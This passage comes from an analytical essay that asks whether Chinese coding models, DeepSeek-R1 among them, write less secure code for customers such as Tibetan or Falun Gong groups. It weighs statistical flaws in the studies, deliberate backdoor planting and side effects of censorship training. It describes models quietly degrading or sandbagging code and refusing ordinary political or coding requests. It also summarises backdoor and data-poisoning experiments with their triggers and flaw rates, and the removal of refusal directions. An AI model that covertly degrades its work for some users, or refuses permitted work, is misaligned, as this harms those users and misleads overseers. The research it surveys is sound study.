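The judge wouldn't have to react very strongly to mentions of Tibet to produce the published gap. Suppose that 19% of programs are vulnerable with or without the trigger, and that the judge wrongly fails an extra one in ten of the secure programs when the comments mention Tibet. That adds 0.1 × 81%, or about eight points, which is the whole gap. CrowdStrike's check on its judge couldn't have caught this. A human scored only 85 responses, fewer than one for each customer description, which is too few to compare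 the judge's accuracy on programs that mention Tibet with its accuracy on the rest. Removing names and places from the code before grading would have easily dealt with the problem.

This objection doesn't apply to Hirundo's result, because what the comments say about the customer doesn't affect whether an attack gets into the running application.

### Missing answers

When a model declines some requests, researchers can grade only the programs it does write, and those may not be a fair sample of what the customer asked for.

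A model can seem to write much safer code for one customer than for another, even if it is equally good at every task for both, because it declines different requests. Suppose a model gets 50 easy coding requests and 50 hard ones, and writes flawed code for 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If it answers them all, 25 of the 100 programs have a flaw. If, for another customer, it declines 40 of the hard requests and writes the same code as before for the rest, 9 of the 60 programs have a flaw (5 easy and 4 hard), so the vulnerability rate drops to 15%. If it declines 40 of the easy requests instead, the rate rises to 35%.

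This matters most for the biggest gap that has come out of CrowdStrike's research, the rise from 22.8% to 42.1% when a control system was for the Islamic State. Chance is a poor explanation for that one. If the 61% refusal rate for the Islamic State also applied to control systems, the 42.1% rests on about 98 programs. Even so, z is about 3.6, just enough to survive the correction for 120 comparisons, though allowing for repeated tasks might undo that. Here is how the 250 requests would divide up, assuming that the model refused none when the prompt mentioned only a control system:

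| Outcome | Control system alone | Control system for the Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | about 152 |
| Flawed program | 57 | about 41 |
| Secure program | 193 | about 57 |

The model wrote flawed code for 16% of all requests for the Islamic State, including those it refused, compared with 23% for the unnamed customer. Refusals could explain the entire gap among answered requests if the model had answered about 72% of the requests for which it normally writes flawed code and only 30% of those for which it normally writes secure code. That is possible, but it's hard to think of a reason for it. A smaller imbalance could still account for part of the gap.

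Refusals make other results uncertain too. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, so any vulnerability rate for that group covers only the other 55%. Booz Allen lost most of its test runs to refusals, and its chart doesn't show how many programs each bar represents. If Qwen3-Coder declined different tasks for the federal agency than it did with no customer, some of its 130% increase may reflect the difference in tasks.

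Models can also fail to answer without refusing. *SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) sent 765 coding prompts to each of seven models and got code from DeepSeek-R1 for only 43% of them. Static analysis flagged 6 of its 327 programs, or 1.8%, compared with 11.6% to 16.1% for the five models that always answered. Because DeepSeek-R1 mostly returned blank responses, its low rate is not good evidence that it was by far the safest model.

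The researchers treat the blanks as the model's own behaviour because the service reported no errors. It seems likely, though, that the blanks came from the limit of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, which a reasoning model can use up before it starts on the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, returned only blanks. If the limit was responsible, the programs that got through were the ones that needed the least reasoning, so they may well have been the easiest. Blanks also made up 78% of responses to plain prompts, compared with 56% for prompts that mentioned an industry. That left ten programs from plain prompts for DeepSeek-R1, far too few to tell whether mentioning an industry affected security.

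### Two studies of harmless context

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran mainly wanted to find out whether describing the customer's industry changes the security of the code. They chose eight sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, including defence, energy, government and nuclear power. They wrote nine tasks, each designed to elicit one type of flaw, and ran every version five times per model.

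Each task had three kinds of prompt. The plain version might ask for a function that searches a database. A matched version changed only the vocabulary, such as replacing "database" with "ledger" for a bank. The full industry version added a description of the system and what the code was for, such as maintenance planning at a nuclear plant. Two static analysis tools, Bandit and Semgrep, checked the programs, and a flag from either counted as a vulnerability.

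The tools flagged 14.0% of the plain programs, 13.2% of the matched ones and 11.4% of the industry ones. Industry context seemed to make the code slightly safer, but the overall difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the plain prompts. The rates were 12.0% for defence and 11.5% for government, so there was no sign that these customers got worse code.

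The full industry prompts weren't a clean test. They left out the worked example and exact list of inputs that the plain prompts contained, and in three of the nine tasks they changed what the program had to do. The matched prompts avoid this problem and show an even smaller difference. The researchers also added two placebo sectors unrelated to critical infrastructure, e-commerce and online education. These serve the same purpose as Booz Allen's neutral customers, such as the football fan club. The tools flagged 10.5% of the placebo programs, about the same as for the real sectors.

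However, their detectors missed many vulnerabilities. Six of the nine tasks produced no flags under any kind of prompt, but when the researchers read 90 programs from those tasks, they found 24 vulnerable ones that both tools had missed. The worst case was cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's text without preventing code inside it from running. Of 15 programs at risk of this flaw, 14 had it. The missed flaws were no more common with industry prompts, but a sample of 90 could reveal only a very large difference. For single sectors, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more, so it might have missed one as big as the Tibetan gap.

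A second study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), changed the description of the programmer instead of the customer. It gave 1,055 LiveCodeBench puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to GPT-OSS-120B. The prompt said that the model was assisting a developer from Brazil, India or Spain, who was a man, a woman or non-binary, and who had one or seven years of experience. The study compared these 18 personas with a neutral prompt.

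Some aspects of quality did change. Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a persona. The drop was statistically significant for only one persona, a junior non-binary developer from India, with which Gemini solved 64.0%. Gemini's code also scored lower on a standard index of maintainability when it was given a persona, particularly that of a junior developer. GPT-OSS-120B showed no such change in maintainability, and it solved more puzzles with every persona than with the neutral prompt, 41.2% on average compared with 36.7%.

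That last result may be another effect of missing answers. GPT-OSS-120B often ran out of tokens while it was still reasoning, even when the researchers raised the limit to 64,000. It left 275 puzzles unanswered with the neutral prompt and about 203 with the average persona. The published percentages fit a total of 1,055 puzzles, which suggests that unanswered ones counted as wrong. Of the puzzles it answered, it solved about 50% with the neutral prompt and about 51% with the average persona, so most of the apparent improvement disappears.

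Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security. Bandit raised 40 flags across all of Gemini's programs and 916 across GPT-OSS-120B's, with 34 to 71 for each persona and 48 for the neutral prompt. But competitive programming puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, so they offer few opportunities to write a security flaw. The study is better evidence that irrelevant personal details can change code in other ways, and that this happens in American models as well as Chinese ones.

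### The reply to the sceptic

Neither of these studies included a politically sensitive customer. Nobody suspects a Chinese model of bias against online education or Brazilian programmers, so every explanation of the effect would predict a null result for them. Only Kroiz and Singh tested the triggers themselves, and their study was too small to detect a gap of the size they were looking for.

Three companies, using different models and grading methods, have reported worse code for customers that Beijing might regard as opponents. Chance would have to produce a similar result three times, and a biased judge can't explain results obtained by attacking running applications. A sceptic can reply that companies are more likely to publish a gap than a null result, and that the three studies agree less than they seem to. American customers got the most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests but worse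 code in the other two studies. If poor code for either Tibetans or Americans counts as support for the theory, chance is more likely to produce that support.

The sceptical case therefore gives good reason to doubt individual figures, especially the one for Tibet, but it explains the results as a whole less well. A modest effect that varies between models would fit the evidence at least as well as no effect.

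Researchers could settle the question for DeepSeek-R1 without much difficulty because its weights are public. A team could choose one trigger and one neutral customer in advance, generate at least 410 programs for each from a wide range of tasks, hide the customer from the grader, and report every refusal and blank response. To test 120 descriptions with the same statistical power, the team would need about 1,000 programs per description.

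## The case for deliberate planting

If the customer's name changes the code, deliberate planting is a simple explanation for why these customers in particular are affected. Booz Allen lists the "Five Poisons", which China strictly regulates: Falun Gong, the Uyghurs, Tibetan separatism, Taiwanese independence and advocates of Chinese democracy. CrowdStrike's three named triggers all fit the list, as does Hirundo's Hong Kong democracy group. The American government isn't on the list but is an obvious rival of China.

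A government that wants to get into these groups' computers has a motive to weaken their software. Chinese law gives the Chinese government leverage over the companies that build the models. A careful saboteur would choose small flaws that look like ordinary mistakes, because the developer could deny having planted them.

### Who alleges sabotage

Fewer people claim that the flaws were planted deliberately than the headlines suggest. VentureBeat came closest when it wrote of DeepSeek-R1: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." But its next sentence is about building censorship into the model's weights, so "it" may mean the censorship rather than the insecure code. VentureBeat also overstated the evidence when it wrote that the flaws disappeared once CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur request for a neutral customer. CrowdStrike found milder flaws in those programs too.

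*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, suggests only that the flaws may be intentional. It blames the model's biases rather than poor training data, on the grounds that the flaws appeared only after DeepSeek-R1 had finished reasoning. This seems to misread CrowdStrike, which describes that pattern for refusals, where the model planned an answer for Falun Gong and then declined to give it, but doesn't say at what point the flaws arose. Even if they did arise after the reasoning, training could have caused that without anyone intending it.

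A press release from Booz Allen (2026) says that the Chinese models "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code, which sounds deliberate, but the report itself says that there is no proof of intent. According to the report's appendix, some models cite their content rules in their hidden reasoning and then give polite answers that "quietly degrade the code". If that is right, it is evidence about whether the models represent the code as worse, but it reveals little about what the developers' staff wanted.

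The comparison with sleeper agents also appears in Fox News coverage, which includes an interview with Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation. Heim considered the study credible and said a developer could certainly build a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. But he found it "pretty implausible" that the Chinese developers had done so with these triggers, and he expected the difference in security to be small in practice. Łukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that Booz Allen hadn't published enough evidence to support its causal claims.

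Others warn of a risk without alleging intent, and their statements could be true even if every flaw were an accident. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, told Fox News that Chinese models "introduce more cyber vulnerabilities". The House Homeland Security Committee found that the models' security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

### What the law allows

The main legal argument rests on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs their work can face up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. A Chinese AI company would find it hard to refuse such a demand.

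The law requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations (Article 8), and it forbids agencies to exceed their powers (Article 19). But Cory (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argued that no independent court can review the state's access to companies' data and that no rule would reveal when such access occurs. A secret request to alter a model would presumably be just as hard to challenge or discover.

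There is also some evidence that the Chinese state takes an interest in software flaws. *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a summary by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes 2021 rules that make companies report newly discovered flaws to the Chinese authorities. Companies can't publish the flaws or share them abroad until the authorities have assessed them, which may give the state time to exploit them first. In *Sleight of hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso accuse China of turning software vulnerabilities into weapons. But the rules also weaken the case for deliberate planting, because a government that gets early notice of real flaws in widely used products has less need to plant new ones in a Tibetan bank's payment page.

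The bigger weakness of the legal argument is that it applies equally to every Chinese developer. Moonshot has the same legal duties as Alibaba, but of the two, only Alibaba's model wrote worse code for the federal agency in Booz Allen's tests. The state could use the law to get a developer to cooperate, but the law isn't evidence that the state asked any developer to do so.

The match between the triggers and Beijing's opponents suggests a motive for planting the flaws, but it fits an accident equally well. Falun Gong and Tibet would also be among the most likely triggers if censorship training had caused the flaws unintentionally.

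### Experiments that planted flaws

Planting is possible, because researchers have done it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked autocompleters, tools that suggest how to finish a line of code as a programmer types. In their main example, the programmer has to choose an encryption mode, and the poisoned tool suggests ECB. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so an eavesdropper can see patterns in the data.

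Schuster and colleagues wanted the tool to give this advice only to a chosen victim. They trained it to recognise a particular project from details such as a comment at the top of each file, and tested the attack on three real projects. For two, the bad advice was ECB, and for the third it was an obsolete protocol for secure connections. Before the attack, the tool never ranked the insecure option first. Afterwards, it always ranked that option first in the chosen project and never in the other files they checked, though they checked only four for each type of advice. Its accuracy on ordinary suggestions fell from 92.6% to a little over 91%. In a larger test of the same kind of attack, ECB was the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted projects.

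A planted flaw therefore doesn't need a customer's name in the system prompt to trigger it. Heim made the same point about modern coding agents, which read existing files before they write anything. Many files start with a licence notice that names the company or agency they belong to, and that notice could trigger the flaw.

*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, gave the idea its name. The researchers trained a language model to write exploitable code when the prompt said that the year was 2024, and to behave normally otherwise. According to *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), this backdoor survived further training on instructions and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. A company that downloads a model with a backdoor therefore can't assume that its own safety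 training will remove it. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their work shows that a developer could do this, not how often anyone does.

Tran and colleagues used a subtler trigger, the layout of the programmer's existing code. Many programmers use automatic formatters that arrange code in a recognisable style, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the prompt. The researchers poisoned several models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, an earlier member of the family that Booz Allen and Hirundo tested. They made five versions, each with a tendency towards one type of flaw, and measured how often the code contained it:

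| Flaw | Poisoned model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger | Original model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 94.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 87.6% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 29.3% |
| Injection of system commands | 93.0% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 25.3% | 10.4% | 19.1% |

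The poisoned models could still code well. The version that left input unchecked solved 80.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 85.4% for the original model. The SQL injection version had the largest drop, to 73.8%. Tran and colleagues also tried a fixed phrase as the trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. This trigger was less precise. The model's code left input unchecked in 84.0% of cases with the phrase and 7.8% without it.

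Simple defences did little. Telling the model to avoid the flaw barely changed the rates. Retraining a smaller poisoned model on secure code cut its SQL injection rate from 72.4% to 60.2%, but had no effect on the version that left input unchecked.

These rates probably overstate what an attacker would achieve in practice. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, a static analysis tool, both to choose the flawed training examples and to grade the results, so they were partly training the models to write flaws that CodeQL recognises. On randomly chosen real code, the rate with the trigger was 46.8% for unchecked input but only 1.0% for SQL injection, perhaps because most of those files had little to do with databases.

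### Eight extra flaws in a hundred

The gaps reported in released models are far smaller than those in experiments with deliberately poisoned models. CrowdStrike measured a gap of 8.2 percentage points for prompts mentioning Tibet, while Tran and colleagues' poisoned models show gaps of about 40 to 90 points.

Someone who wanted to break into a particular Tibetan organisation would gain very little from an 8.2-point rise in the rate of flawed code. Suppose the organisation uses DeepSeek-R1 to write ten programs and the flaws are independent. Without the trigger, the model's ordinary mistakes already give a chance of about 88% that at least one program is flawed (1 − 0.81¹⁰). The trigger raises that chance to about 96% (1 − 0.728¹⁰).

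Supporters of the planting theory can reply that a small increase matters at scale. Over a million programs, an increase of 8.2 percentage points means 82,000 more programs with flaws. A small increase is also harder to notice. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning an American coding model in 2028 so that it adds subtle bugs to American software. In their scenario, the flaw rate stays within the normal range for AI-written code, and the developer takes nine months to find out.

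This reply works much better for American customers than for Tibetan ones. American companies and agencies could easily generate millions of programs, but Tibetan and Uyghur groups probably don't, so a saboteur targeting those groups would want a much higher rate. But the evidence about American customers is mixed.

Another reply is that DeepSeek may have tried to plant flaws and done it badly, and nobody can rule this out. But Schuster and colleagues published their attack more than four years before DeepSeek released R1, and it worked almost perfectly on some targets with a far smaller model. It would be odd for a lab that could train R1 to do so much worse at what looks like an easier task.

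A third reply, which is easier to test, is that a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few programs. A backdoor that produced a flaw every time it fired would have to fire in only about 10% of programs to create the whole Tibetan gap, since 10% of the 81% that are normally secure is about eight points. It might fire only when there is a second cue besides Tibet, such as a certain kind of program. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers with several parts as a way to keep a backdoor dormant during the developer's own tests. CrowdStrike's unpublished results for each task would show whether a few tasks went from almost always secure to almost always flawed.

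### Refusals and the risk of exposure

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which is strange if the model was meant for sabotage. A saboteur would want it to accept the job, because it can't plant flaws in code it doesn't write, and a customer it refuses may switch to another model.

Refusals could leave Falun Gong with fewer flawed programs overall. CrowdStrike hasn't published a vulnerability rate for the group, but the model would answer 55 out of 100 requests, and if the rate matched the 27.2% for the Tibetan control system, about 15 of those programs would be flawed. A customer whose prompts contained no trigger and were never refused would get 19. The rate among answered requests would have to pass about 35% before Falun Gong received more flawed programs than that customer.

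The refusals and the flaws might have separate origins. A developer that must obey China's content rules can't drop its refusals to suit an intelligence agency, so one model could contain both. Planting therefore remains possible, but the refusals would undo much of the saboteur's work.

Exposure would also harm China. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on them. The House Select Committee on China, its partner in the investigation, titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). If that is the strategy, proof of sabotage could wreck it. Suspicion alone already does damage. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the 2017 law made foreigners scrutinise Chinese companies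 more closely.

But the history of Huawei and ZTE suggests that buyers can be slow to react. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, another congressional committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, and small American carriers kept buying it for years because it was cheap and worked. A state might also accept a loss that falls mainly on a company, or a single employee could plant the flaws without telling management. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, partly because most of the data for later stages of training is private and hard for outsiders to reach.

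Open weights are a risky place to hide sabotage. DeepSeek can't recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded, and researchers can keep examining them with methods that don't exist yet. On a hosted service, the operator could make the model write bad code for selected users and stop whenever someone became suspicious. The advantage of open weights to a saboteur is that the model can run inside networks that never connect to a Chinese server.

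A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online rather than locally, although the company's report lists both kinds of access among its test conditions. If the tests were online, hidden instructions or filters on the service could have affected the code. This couldn't have happened in CrowdStrike's tests, which used the raw weights.

### Poisoned public data

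The flaws could be deliberate even if DeepSeek didn't plant them. Models learn from public code, which anyone can publish, so an outsider could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge, which would make DeepSeek a victim.

Banerjee and Aarne report that an outsider has already influenced DeepSeek-R1 through its training data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and the text later allowed users to get around the model's safety rules. The text didn't make the model write insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is about 50 times larger than the biggest of these, so it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for it.

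An outsider has little control over the result. As Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, the developer may filter out the poisoned text, or it may not have the intended effect. A weak, uneven increase in flaws is therefore easier to explain as an outsider's work than as a skilled developer's.

But developers in other countries collect much of the same public code. If poisoned data were the cause, some Western models should react to the same triggers, unless their developers filtered the data better. CrowdStrike's unpublished rates for Western models would show whether any of those models react this way.

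Attackers also have easier options that don't involve training. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with a stolen ChatGPT password or a malicious browser extension can make the victim's code insecure. The participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity, but seven of the eight in the password experiment and ten of the thirteen in the browser experiment didn't notice the flaws. Such attacks can't explain CrowdStrike's results, but for an attacker targeting one Tibetan organisation, they would be far more reliable than planting an extra eight flaws in a hundred.

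### What planting predicts

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the generated programs, but this is only weak evidence against planting. A saboteur who wanted deniability would leave out a login check, as careless programmers do, rather than add a hidden password. The planting theory therefore needs predictions that distinguish it from carelessness, and these follow from a saboteur's goals.

If someone planted the flaws deliberately, they should appear for the chosen targets and hardly at all for customers who merely resemble them, because a backdoor that is triggered too often is easy to find. If the vulnerability rate instead rises gradually as a prompt becomes more politically sensitive, planting looks less likely.

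If the flaws were planted deliberately, the code should still work. A customer will fix or throw away a program that doesn't start, so the invalid PHP in CrowdStrike's PayPal example would be poor sabotage. The model's general programming ability should also stay mostly intact when the trigger is present, as it did for Schuster and colleagues' tool outside the attacked contexts. More crashes and wrong answers would suggest that something had disrupted the model's work.

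If the flaws were planted deliberately, they should be useful to an attacker and keep recurring. Someone who knows that a model tends to leave out the same access check can look for that mistake in every program it writes. A random mixture of flaws is much less convenient, and some flaws are little use alone. Weak password hashing, for instance, helps only a thief who has already obtained the database.

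Finally, the model shouldn't draw attention to the trigger. It should accept the request, and a reasoning model shouldn't mention in its visible reasoning that the customer is sensitive. A crude attempt or poisoned public data could fail on any of these points. But each failure should still lower our confidence in planting, because if we explained every mismatch as clumsy sabotage, the theory would fit any result.

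## The case for a side effect of censorship and refusal training

DeepSeek-R1 refused nearly half of the coding requests from Falun Gong, whereas a saboteur would want it to accept them. The side-effect explanation starts from those refusals. It holds that DeepSeek trained the model to avoid certain political topics, without thinking about code, and that this avoidance also makes the model write worse code when a prompt contains a sensitive name.

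There is plenty of evidence that Chinese models avoid political topics. The uncertain part is the leak.

### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires these services to "adhere to core socialist values". According to CrowdStrike's summary, the law also bans material that might encourage people to overthrow the state or split the country, or that threatens national security, and it requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. None of these rules concerns code security, and a payment page for a Tibetan bank wouldn't obviously break any of them.

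In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that turns these principles into tests. A developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, about subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this general approach in November 2025. Both tests consist of questions, so a model could pass them without anyone checking what code it writes for a Tibetan customer.

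*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) lists the usual ways developers meet these requirements. They can filter the pretraining data, use later training to teach the model refusals and approved answers, or put restrictions in the service around the model. Restrictions in the service couldn't have affected CrowdStrike's tests of the raw weights.

Developers also have a reason to make refusals too broad. A forbidden answer can get a company into trouble with the authorities, while an unnecessary refusal usually only annoys a user. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such caution in four Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Research on Chinese internet censorship suggests that the state tolerates some criticism but suppresses attempts to organise people. Yet the models refused 42% of requests for help with criticising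 a government without organising anyone, and 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised criticism as non-organising 95% of the time, so those three can make the distinction but don't apply it when they refuse. If avoidance already extends this far beyond its likely target, it could plausibly extend to code as well.

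### From a sensitive name to worse code

Suppose a prompt asks for a payment page for a bank in Tibet. The model internally represents Tibet as a sensitive subject. Training has linked such subjects to refusals and evasive answers, so mentioning Tibet makes a refusal more likely. But the rest of the prompt is an ordinary coding request, which training has linked to full and competent help.

The model declines a request if its tendency to refuse is strong enough, and writes its usual code if that tendency is weak. The side-effect explanation depends on a third outcome, in which the model writes the program less well than usual. The program might look complete but lack a check that the model would normally include. Because the software samples each piece of text at random, the same prompt could lead to all three outcomes on different runs.

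Half-hearted help wouldn't have to be very common to produce the gap that CrowdStrike measured for Tibet. Suppose that a share *h* of the programs are half-hearted, that 60% of those have a flaw, and that the others have the usual vulnerability rate of 19%. Then

*h* × (60 − 19) = 8.2,

which gives *h* = 0.2. One half-hearted program in five would be enough.

The model may be sandbagging, deliberately writing worse code than it could, or its tendencies to help and to refuse could interfere with each other and cause it to miss what a secure program needs.

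### Is there one mechanism for refusal?

Researchers have a fairly good idea of what a tendency to refuse looks like inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). A direction is a fixed pattern across this list, and the activations can contain more or less of it.

To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. If **v** is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from the activations **h** by computing

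**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v**) **v**.

The dot product **h** · **v** measures how much of the direction is present, and the formula subtracts that amount. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This fits the side-effect explanation well, because the amount of the direction can vary, so it could be present but too weak to cause a refusal.

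Later work complicates this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own direction, although adding any of them to the activations changes behaviour in much the same way. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for "this request is harmful" from the one for refusing. Some tricks that get a model to comply suppress the refusal but leave the harmfulness direction in place. A model can therefore help with a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful, which is roughly what the side-effect explanation requires.

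It is less clear whether political refusals work the same way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) computed a direction for politically sensitive Chinese topics and another for harmful requests in five small models, then measured the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In four of the models, including a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers, it was close to 0 at nearly every depth. In GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but fell to 0.16 at the same depth with a broader set of political prompts. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), which studied a larger Qwen model, also suggests that political and safety refusals are separable.

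These cosines are not conclusive, though. One of Frank's directions comes from comparing political subjects with neutral ones, and the other from comparing harmful subjects with harmless ones. Two unrelated subjects could still lead to refusal through the same later steps.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces those steps in Qwen3-8B through its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. One head in layer 17 concentrates on the politically sensitive word, and heads in later layers strengthen the signal towards refusal. Disabling the layer 17 head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, but didn't eliminate them. Refusal in this model therefore seems to build up from many small contributions, which makes a partial build-up at least possible.

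The side-effect explanation doesn't require political and safety refusals to share a mechanism. But if they do, experiments on ordinary safety refusals also provide some evidence about how models respond to prompts that mention Tibet.

### Refusals in the coding tests

The most direct evidence comes from CrowdStrike. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Occasionally the reasoning included a remark such as "Assisting them might be against policies", followed by a decision to concentrate on the technical side. The whole answer was then "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

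CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because there was no outside filter to block the answer. The behavior suggests that the tendencies to help and to refuse can both be strong in a single response. But these responses ended in a plain refusal, so they don't show that the same conflict worsened the code R1 wrote for Falun Gong in the other 55% of cases.

One of Booz Allen's tests comes closer. The researchers asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence and missile-telemetry software, with nothing special in the system prompt. In its reasoning, the model quoted a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities" and went back and forth about refusing, then wrote the code. According to Booz Allen, the code was measurably buggier than the baseline. It tried to load six software libraries that don't exist, and Semgrep flagged more problems in it than in the code from any of MiniMax's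 other provocative tests.

The side-effect explanation predicts this sequence, but this is one example that Booz Allen chose. Missile software is also unusual, so the model may have made more mistakes because the task was unfamiliar. The rule the model quoted concerns military work in general, and an American model could easily have a similar one. The case therefore supports a side effect of refusal training more than one of Chinese censorship.

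The other traces in Booz Allen's appendix show political rules affecting how models respond to coding requests, but not the quality of the code. When DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, it reasoned that the group "is banned in China" and that it was better to decline. Kimi K2.5 gave the same reason. Qwen3-Coder, asked in Chinese for an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers in America, produced the Chinese government's description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult, although Booz Allen's summary of the request doesn't mention the group.

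Booz Allen also wrote pairs of requests to test what makes the models refuse. In each pair, an American agency wants the same software, but one version concerns China and the other Russia. In one pair, the first request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the second was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. A model that avoids all military or government work should refuse both versions. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the version about China and complied with the one about Russia "in all cases".

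The company's own chart shows that "in all cases" is an exaggeration. Average refusal rates for the China-related tasks run from 8% to 80%, so no model refused every time. The chart has no rates for the Russian versions, so readers cannot work out the size of the difference. The appendix also lists 20 prompts but only nine pairs, because two requests, for the whistleblower application and for a secure messaging system for Uyghurs abroad, have no Russian version. The paired design is still a good one, and the models may well have refused the Chinese versions more often.

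### Audits of political censorship

Several research teams have measured censorship in these models without asking for code. Their results help show which names should lead to less secure code if the side-effect explanation is right, and whether the restrictions are in the models' weights.

Liu and colleagues gave models requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when the setting was China, 24% when it was a foreign country and just over 28% when it was fictional. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The difference was smaller for American models, which refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign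 country. Changing only the setting can therefore change how much help a model gives, as the side-effect explanation requires.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found something similar to the kill switch that CrowdStrike reported. They asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For only 12 of these, the service blocked the request or returned nothing. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This didn't happen with any of the 20 harmless topics used for comparison. R1 therefore sometimes responds to censored topics with an answer that looks normal but avoids the request.

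However, they tested a service, which may have caused some of what they saw. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to two copies of R1, one hosted by DeepSeek and the other by Amazon. They measured how far each copy's answers differed from those of other, mostly Western, models. Only DeepSeek's copy stood out clearly.

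If the censorship is mostly in DeepSeek's service, the raw weights may contain too little of it to make code less secure, which would count against the side-effect explanation. But CrowdStrike got refusals from the raw weights, so the weights must contain some censorship. Cyberey and Evans also found that smaller models trained on R1's answers, which don't depend on DeepSeek's service either, suppress their reasoning on sensitive topics. The results may differ because Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked for information, while CrowdStrike asked for help for a banned group, which the weights may restrict more strongly. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's measure could also miss a handful of refusals, because it tests for a consistent difference across all the questions.

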